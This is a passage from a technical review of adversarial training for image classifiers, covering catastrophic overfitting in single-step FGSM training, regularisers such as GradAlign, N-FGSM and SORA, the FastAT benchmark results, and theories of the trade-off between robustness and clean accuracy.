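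Wang and colleagues suggest that updating so few weights acts as a regulariser and reduces robust overfitting. Their main evidence is SAFT's lead over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but this lead is only 0.45 points under AutoAttack, which is within sampling error. With two other transformers, full fine-tuning was more robust by 2.1 and 2.7 points. The results on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, are more encouraging. SAFT had 28.20% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 25.05% for full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning was 2.8 points more accurate on clean images.

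Ordinary pretraining seems to help clean accuracy more than robustness. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B was more accurate on clean images than the ResNet-18 baselines trained from scratch with PGD-AT, by 2 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny-ImageNet, but it was 2 to 6 points less robust on all three. The Tiny-ImageNet result overstates the benefit of pretraining, because that dataset is a subset of ImageNet and the network had already learned its classes. The fine-tuning runs used a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255. Raising the budget gradually from a smaller value might preserve more of the pretrained features, but testing that would require runs that differ only in the schedule.

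## Regularising single-step adversarial training

Single-step training makes adversarial training cheaper by replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full budget at once:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Single-step adversarial training uses two gradient computations per update instead of the eight for seven-step PGD, so an epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. However, it is prone to a kind of overfitting that can destroy a network's robustness within an epoch, and most regularisers for single-step training are designed to prevent this.

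Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training because the resulting networks failed under stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by starting the attack from a random point within the budget. These are their results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
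|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" concludes that adversarial training using FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but this holds only in comparison with the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD. In the paper's own PGD run, robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with FGSM.

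Much of the speed-up came from changes other than the switch to FGSM. FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 83 hours for a full run of the original PGD code. With the same network, learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic as FGSM, PGD needed only 17 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two networks with 0.00% robust accuracy underwent what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy rises normally at first, then falls to almost zero within a few updates. At the same time, accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 using FGSM with a random start. The network correctly classified 48.19% of clean images, 70.83% under FGSM and none under ten-step PGD, so the FGSM perturbations made the images easier for it to classify.

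In catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy collapses on the training images as well as on new ones, whereas robust overfitting is slower and milder and lowers it only on new images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) therefore describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to a weak attack, not to the training set. The paper also reports it with a one-step version of the DeepFool attack, so it isn't limited to FGSM.

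A random start may only delay the collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that training on CIFAR-10 collapsed at around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and at around epoch 180 with a random start. The 12-minute runs of Wong and colleagues lasted only about 30 epochs, too few to show a collapse that late.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to check PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop training when it drops. This preserved the robustness of plain FGSM in the table above, but clean accuracy was 14 points lower because training ended so early.

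### Why one gradient step stops working

FGSM works well if the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, p its sign, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Moving every pixel value by α in the direction p gives

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^\top Hp .$$

If the loss is linear, the last term is zero and the largest allowed step is the best one. If pᵀHp is strongly negative, the loss peaks at

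$$\alpha^*=-\frac{\|g\|_1}{p^\top Hp}$$

and is back at its starting value by 2α*. Suppose the peak is at 3/255. PGD with steps of 2/255 can find points close to it, but a single step of 8/255 overshoots and produces an image with a lower loss than the original. Training on that image doesn't correct the weakness at 3/255. Teymourian and colleagues argue that it distorts the loss further, which would explain why single-step training rarely recovers.

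Their experiments fit this account. When they attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes, it stayed accurate at 6/255 but failed at 2/255, although the smaller step changes the image less. They call this epsilon overfitting. In another run, the gradients at nearby points began to point in different directions around batch 3,775, while FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated only around batch 3,825. The curvature therefore came first, but that alone doesn't prove it caused the collapse.

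It is less clear why the loss becomes curved. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) proposes non-robust features as one possible cause. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, instead attribute it to tiny gradient entries. The sign function turns even a nearly zero entry into a full-size change, so fragile entries can determine much of the perturbation. They therefore set the smallest entries to zero before the step. They do not explain why a large weight update then destroys robustness.

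### Larger starting noise

A random start also makes the average perturbation smaller. If the starting noise is uniform between −ε and ε and independent of the step's direction, a step of 1.25ε followed by clipping to the budget changes each pixel value by 0.86ε on average. With a step of 2ε, the 16/255 setting that collapsed, every value ends up at the edge of the budget wherever it started, as in plain FGSM.

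Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, attributed the success of random starts to these smaller perturbations. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It doubles the range of the noise and doesn't clip the result to the budget:

$$x'=x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim U(-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon).$$

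N-FGSM changes values by 1.25ε on average, and can move a single value by up to 3ε. But it collapses much less often than FGSM with an ordinary random start. Teymourian and colleagues think varied perturbations stop the network from learning to resist only one step size. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to the images might be enough to prevent the collapse, without an explicit penalty.

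N-FGSM needs no extra gradient computations, but it can lower clean accuracy. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured 79.05% clean and 43.95% AutoAttack accuracy for N-FGSM, compared with 82.61% and 42.48% for the ordinary random start.

### Penalties on curvature and output changes

GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point:

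$$\Omega=1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x,y),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

GradAlign's penalty is zero when the loss is linear, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so the network can't reduce it simply by making them smaller. GradAlign allowed FGSM training with larger perturbation budgets and narrowed the gap to ten-step PGD. However, it slows training because the penalty itself contains gradients, which have to be differentiated again to update the weights.

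ELLE, a 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues, avoids this by comparing losses instead of gradients. It picks two random points, x_a and x_b, near the image and a random point between them, x_c = (1 − a)x_a + a x_b. The penalty is

$$E=\big|L(x_c,y)-(1-a)L(x_a,y)-aL(x_b,y)\big|^2.$$

If the loss is linear between the two points, E is zero. For a quadratic loss, E equals (½a(1 − a)dᵀHd)², where d = x_b − x_a, so it penalises both positive and negative curvature. Squaring can make the penalty very large. Teymourian and colleagues saw values around 10²⁰ on wide networks, which often caused numerical overflow and ruined the training run.

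NuAT, by Sriramanan and colleagues (2021), acts on the network's outputs:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|f(X')-f(X)\big\|_* .$$

Here f(X) and f(X′) are the outputs for a batch of clean and attacked images respectively, with one row per image. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* adds up the singular values of their difference. Suppose the attack changes the outputs of two images by one unit each. The penalty is √2 if both outputs move in the same direction, but 2 if they move at right angles to each other. Relative to changes in the same direction, NuAT therefore penalises varied changes more heavily than a sum of squares would. It uses the penalty both to create the attack and to update the weights.

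### SORA's adaptive step size

SORA keeps the single step but shortens it when the loss is curved. A network normally computes a gradient at the attacked image anyway when it updates its weights. Extending that computation back to the pixels gives g′, the image gradient after the step. For a quadratic loss, pᵀg′ = ‖g‖₁ + αpᵀHp, so the best step is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

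In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, which makes the rule a heuristic rather than the exact optimum. It averages the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ over recent batches, limits α* to 2ε, and gives each pixel value a random step between zero and α*. With a budget of 8/255, α* stays at its limit of 16/255 when the average ratio is above about 0.68, and falls to about 5/255 when the ratio is zero.

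Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other methods across several datasets and networks. These are average AutoAttack accuracies over three seeds. PathMNIST is a set of medical images, and PGD-2 and PGD-10 are PGD-AT with two and ten steps:

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
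| FGSM with random start | 42.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 43.63 | 7.74 | 0.77 |
| ELLE | 40.63 | 16.89 | 0.67 | 34.60 |
| NuAT | 45.90 | 7.13 | 2.54 | 10.43 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 45.26 | 23.74 | 1.90 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 44.96 | 23.77 | 35.54 |
| PGD-2 | 42.30 | 42.69 | 22.29 | 40.84 |
| PGD-10 | 46.15 | 47.17 | 25.20 | 50.70 |

SORA and N-FGSM are almost equally robust on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step for nearly the whole run, so it worked much like a fixed-step method with plenty of noise. The adaptive step mattered on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random variation in step size lowered accuracy only to 45.35%, which suggests that on this dataset choosing the right step size matters more than varying it.

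The PathMNIST comparison may slightly favour SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues did some of their tuning on that dataset. They did no further tuning for TissueMNIST, another medical dataset. On TissueMNIST with a PreActResNet-18, N-FGSM was 1.1 points more robust, and SORA was 1.4 points more accurate on clean images.

Adding a second attack step is also a strong alternative. PGD-2 takes three gradient computations per update instead of two, and on PathMNIST it was 5.3 points more robust than SORA but 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. Using ten steps improved robustness by another ten points.

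### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and published the results in April 2026. They used a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, with 100 epochs, three seeds and no extra data. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Accuracies are percentages, AA is AutoAttack, and times are for CIFAR-10:

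| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | Seconds | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 | 59.11 | 21.44 | 51.37 | 17.04 |
| PGD-AT with averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 57.62 | 26.90 | 48.07 | 19.77 |
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 | 39.50 | 16.62 | 39.99 | 14.87 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 49.00 | 21.42 | 43.91 | 16.33 |
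| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 53.22 | 24.86 | 47.50 | 18.79 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 | 54.61 | 25.37 | 45.43 | 17.87 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 32.46 | 2,943 | 47.48 | 21.21 | 43.70 | 18.81 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 52.63 | 14.41 | 26.63 | 10.20 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 49.89 | 2,647 | 56.61 | 26.29 | 47.89 | 19.55 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 50.47 | 26.64 | 44.80 | 19.88 |
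| SSAT | 84.80 | 38.33 | 2,121 | 66.79 | 18.83 | 59.82 | 11.94 |

The conclusion depends on whether the PGD-AT baseline uses weight averaging. Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list PGD-AT both with and without averaging. The *FastAT Benchmark* website doesn't resolve the contradiction. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD-AT used 1.30 GB of memory, while averaged PGD-AT, FGSM and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. The gap was also 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, although total memory use was more than three times as high. Extra copies of the weights would produce a fixed gap like this, so plain PGD-AT was probably the only method without averaging, which makes the averaged version the fair baseline.

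Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. Under AutoAttack, several easily beat plain PGD-AT, but none beat the averaged version on either CIFAR dataset. LIET, an earlier method by Pan, Yao and two colleagues, beat the averaged version by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between seeds. Its accuracy on clean images was 3.3 points lower than the averaged version's on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 points lower on CIFAR-100.

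FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack using gradient information from earlier in training, came closest to averaged PGD-AT overall. It was at most 0.6 points less robust and 2.6 points less accurate on clean images, and it took less than 40% of the time. However, it needs far more memory on Tiny-ImageNet, at 18.6 GB compared with 4.6 GB. GradAlign is harder to justify because it took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, about a quarter longer than PGD-AT.

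### Failures that checkpoint selection can hide

Pan and Yao measured 37.28% robust accuracy for plain FGSM, although others found that it had collapsed to zero by the end of training. Pan and Yao's selection rule probably picked a checkpoint from before the collapse, since Wong and colleagues got a similar 38.86% by stopping early. The benchmark's averages can therefore make a method look more stable than it is over a full run.

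The rule doesn't catch every failure either. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25.27 points over the three seeds. If two of the runs scored about the same, they reached roughly 47% and the third only 3%. By the same calculation, the failed run scored about 47% under ten-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD. This suggests gradient masking, which a check with ten-step PGD would miss.

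NuAT was stable on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, perhaps partly because of the strength of its penalty. Teymourian and colleagues found that the usual penalty weight, λ = 4, made training collapse on datasets with more classes, so they lowered it to 1 and got 22.19% on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network. But their ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 with λ = 4 averaged 18.60%, compared with Pan and Yao's 50.10%. The two groups used different training settings, so NuAT's good CIFAR-10 result may depend on details such as averaging, label smoothing or the choice of checkpoint.

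A method can also avoid complete collapse but still trade a lot of robustness for clean accuracy. SSAT, another method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, reached 66.79% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 9.2 points above averaged PGD-AT, but its robust accuracy was 8.1 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 11.8 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.8 points lower.

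## Why clean accuracy falls

In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points, and researchers still disagree about why. If the features that make a classifier accurate are also easy to attack, no training method can avoid the drop. But if the cause is too little data, too few weights or an unsuitable loss function, better training could recover the lost accuracy.

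### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known argument that the cost is unavoidable. In general form, their example has a strong feature that equals the label y with probability p, and many weak features with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. They proved that if a classifier of any kind has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta\qquad\text{for an }\ell_\infty\text{ budget }\varepsilon\ge 2\eta .$$

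An attack of size 2η moves the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. If the strong feature was right, the attacked input then has the same distribution as an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, so the share of these attacked inputs it classifies correctly equals the share of those ordinary inputs it misclassifies. With p = 0.95, inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 percentage points of robust accuracy.

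Under this bound, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data can't change this, because the bound applies even to a learner that knows the exact distribution.

The bound holds only with a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, weak features that overlap between the classes, and a budget of at least 2η. This budget can be small compared with the strong feature, which is 1 or −1. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 is enough for over 99% clean accuracy, so the attack needs a budget of only 0.06.

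However, an attack of this size also changes the correct label. In the earlier example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, a typical attack makes the weak features favour the wrong class by odds of about e³² to 1, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to 1. Someone who knew the distribution and saw only the attacked input would therefore favour the wrong class by odds of about four trillion to one. Researchers usually justify their attack budgets by saying that the attack leaves the true label unchanged, which is not true here.

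Defending against a less extreme attack can also lower clean accuracy, however much data is available. Suppose two equally common classes have two independent, normally distributed features with standard deviation 1 and means (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The best classifier for clean inputs gives the first feature twice the weight of the second and gets 86.8% right. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can move the second feature's mean to zero in both classes, so the best linear classifier under attack ignores that feature. This raises robust accuracy from 67.3% to 69.1% but lowers clean accuracy to 84.1%.

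*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. It proves that adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data, when the signal has two or more latent dimensions. With only one dimension, the attack can change the classifier's scale but not its direction, so clean predictions stay the same.

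### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap like this. They compared every image with the training images of other classes, and recorded the smallest ℓ∞ distance in each dataset. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet classes:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
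|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are almost seven times the perturbation budget apart. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier is possible if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. Changing an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so both the original and the altered image are classified correctly. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

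The measurements cover only images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues accept that other images from different classes may be closer together, but expect such cases to be too rare to matter on the test sets. The ℓ∞ distance is a weak test of class separation because it depends only on the colour value that differs most. Almost any two different photographs, even of the same class, differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values. Large distances might therefore show only that the datasets are sparse. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the usual budget made 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images unrecognisable or misleading to people, so some images have ambiguous neighbours outside the dataset.

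Even if the perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. The construction requires knowing the distance to every possible image of a class, but a learner has only the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cautions that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if one exists and accurate classifiers are easy to learn. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of tasks in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so a learner can easily find this rule and reach 100% clean accuracy. Every task in the family also has a fully robust classifier, but learning the sign rule doesn't reveal it.

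In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy almost entirely on new images. The adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% after ordinary training. This favours explanations based on limited data, but it doesn't rule out those based on fragile features, because a network can also memorise training images whose features conflict.

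Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 91.83% to 93.46%, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 58.12% to 63.24%. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust method rose only from 85.55% to 86.43% with dropout, still more than seven points below ordinary training. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, but a gap this large leaves the question open.

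### Correct examples that raise clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and every label is correct. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robust accuracy needs more data, but this result concerns clean error.

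Their simplest example is a linear regression with three weights, where the learner picks the smallest weights (in ℓ2 norm) that fit the data. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1):

1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. It reveals the third weight and nothing about the others, so the learner chooses (0, 0, 1). Its only mistake is in the first weight.
2. Add the input (1, 1, 0), also with its correct target of 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5.
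3. The mistake in the first weight has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.

Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of the first two features on new inputs. If the features are uncorrelated, adding the extra example changes the expected squared error from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is an increase if λ₂ > 3λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the extra example is correct.

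Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let w be the error in the weights that remains after adding the examples, and v the part that they remove. With Σ for the matrix of average products of the features, clean error falls by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v .$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and larger in magnitude. The harm disappears if the examples determine every weight. It also disappears if all features are uncorrelated and equally large, because the learner's bias towards small weights then matches what matters for accuracy on new inputs.

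A curve-fitting example illustrates how adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. The true function is a staircase, and the few training points taken from it lie almost on a straight line. An ordinary smooth fit gives that line, which is nearly right everywhere. If training also requires the curve to stay flat around each point, as the staircase does, the smoothest curve that meets these conditions is far from the true function where there are no points.

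Unlabelled inputs can prevent this harm. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) notes that an ordinary model needs only a few labels to fit the overall trend, so it can label more inputs for training the robust model. Carmon and colleagues used this method, called robust self-training. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the resulting model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

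Robust self-training doesn't remove the whole cost on CIFAR-10. These are the results of Raghunathan and colleagues for a WideResNet-28-10, with robust accuracy under an attack of 20 gradient steps:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD-AT | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD-AT | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
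| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

PGD-AT's clean accuracy was 7.9 points below that of ordinary training, and 4.6 points below when both used the extra images. The network was the same size in both comparisons, so more data alone recovered part of the lost accuracy.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Robustness to changes that occur naturally in photographs may therefore improve clean accuracy.

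### Networks that are too simple

A robust classifier may also need to be more complex than an accurate one. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) gave an example with n features, each of which equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 features, their sum averages about 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attack with ε = 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse its sign. As in the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, rounding each feature before summing undoes the attack.

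In this example, the conflict between accuracy and robustness exists only for linear classifiers. Nakkiran proved that if a linear classifier weights every feature by 0 or 1, then

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

for some constant γ > 0. Using more features makes such a classifier more accurate and easier to attack, while one extra operation removes the conflict.

In a second example, one easily read feature reveals the label, but the attack can erase it. The other features also determine the label, but through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A simple classifier can use the first feature to be perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such an extreme function is unlikely in nature, but it only needs to be too hard for the networks in use to compute.

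In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) answered Yang and colleagues with an argument about how many weights a network needs. A network with roughly Nd weights can robustly fit N training images of d numbers each, which for CIFAR-10 is about 150 million weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But robustness on new images can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even when the classes are well separated, a linear classifier can divide them and the perturbation budget is tiny. If the images lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number grows exponentially with k instead.

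These are worst-case results, and CIFAR-10 must be easier, because networks with fewer than 400 million weights exceed 70% robust accuracy on it. The results still show that a network can fit attacked versions of its training images and be far too small to be robust on new images, so high training accuracy doesn't rule out a lack of capacity.

### A training target that ignores the true probabilities

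Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the loss function. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities for an image x, and q(x) the network's output. The usual robust loss is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big],$$

where x′ is any image within the budget. Training therefore pushes the output at x′ towards the probabilities at x, although the true probabilities at x′ may be different.

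Suppose a picture has a 0.9 probability of being a dog, and a slightly altered version 0.7. A network that outputs these probabilities has a loss of 0.116 when the attack moves from the first picture to the second, and 0.154 when it moves from the second to the first. A network that outputs 0.8 for both pictures has losses of 0.037 and 0.028 for the same attacks. The usual loss is therefore lower for the flatter network than for the correct one.

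Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network with the true probabilities at the same point:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big].$$

A network with the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, so this loss doesn't penalise accuracy. It still trains on the worst point within the budget. In practice, nobody knows p(x′), so Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

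$$\big|R-C\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{SCORE}\ \le\ R+C .$$

R is the usual robust loss measured with D, and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering R at first lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once R falls below C, the network is smoother than the true probabilities, and lowering R further raises the lower limit. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain robust overfitting.

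Plain distances between the two probability vectors worked badly in training, so the method uses the squared error, which has a similar proven bound. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this change raised PGD-AT's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.39% to 49.41% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. For TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

The gains in clean accuracy were larger with a million generated images. The KL columns come from the earlier runs of Rebuffi and colleagues, and the squared-error runs use β = 4:

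| Dataset | Network | Clean, KL | Clean, squared error | AutoAttack, KL | AutoAttack, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97 | 88.10 | 60.73 | 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94 | 88.57 | 63.58 | 63.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18 | 62.08 | 30.81 | 31.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46 | 63.99 | 33.49 | 33.65 |

Much of this gain may come from the choice of β. With squared error and β = 6, the smaller network reached 86.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lowering β to 3 raised clean accuracy to 88.60% and hardly changed robust accuracy. The comparison does not include KL runs at the smaller values of β.

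The experiments also test the theory only indirectly, because they still use one-hot training labels and keep the target the same across the whole budget. The gains could also come from squared error giving less influence to images that the network gets badly wrong, since it is bounded, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as the true class's probability approaches zero. Lee and colleagues improved robustness by reducing the influence of hard images without changing the type of loss.

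Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains in practice because training data are limited, but they expect it to disappear under SCORE as the data grow. This assumes that an image's most likely label stays the same when the image is perturbed within the attack budget, which is false for images that people misclassify after an attack.

### A penalty on the length of the decision boundary

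Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found an exact formula that covers both overlapping and separated classes. Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to class 1. For any data distribution,

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where εPer_ε(A) is the boundary error from TRADES, the share of correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues showed that Per_ε(A) behaves like a perimeter. For small ε, these inputs form a thin strip along the boundary, and their share is roughly the strip's width times the boundary's length, with more weight where data are dense.

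If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the boundary can run through the gap between them with no data within ε of it, so the model can be robust without losing clean accuracy. If the classes overlap, the boundary has to pass through data, and shortening it to leave fewer points within ε can increase clean errors.

The attack's norm also determines the strip's width. For an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier with weights w, the width on each side is ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This width is ε if the classifier uses one pixel value and about 55ε if it uses all 3,072 equally. The penalty therefore favours boundaries that depend on few pixel values, which is the geometric form of the ℓ1 term in adversarial training.

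*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that as the budget shrinks to zero, adversarial training approaches, under some conditions, the classifier with the shortest boundary among those with the lowest possible clean error. A very small budget therefore only affects which of these equally accurate classifiers training selects.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how far the decision boundary can move as the perturbation budget ε grows. They compare the most robust classifier with the most accurate one, without restricting the type of classifier. Within a bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners, because cutting a corner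 shortens the boundary.

Clean accuracy falls less than these distances suggest. At the most accurate boundary both classes are equally likely, so moving it slightly corrects almost as many errors as it creates. If the difference between the class densities grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, a shift of size s adds clean error of order s². The loss in clean accuracy is then at most of order ε² for a smooth boundary and of order ε for one with corners. In the smooth case, halving ε would cut this upper bound to a quarter.

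Morris and colleagues describe the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved as a result about linear classifiers, but its bound holds for every classifier. The bound is compatible with Morris and colleagues' 2026 theorem because the constants in that theorem depend on the data. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the perturbation budget is large enough to move typical inputs across the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier.

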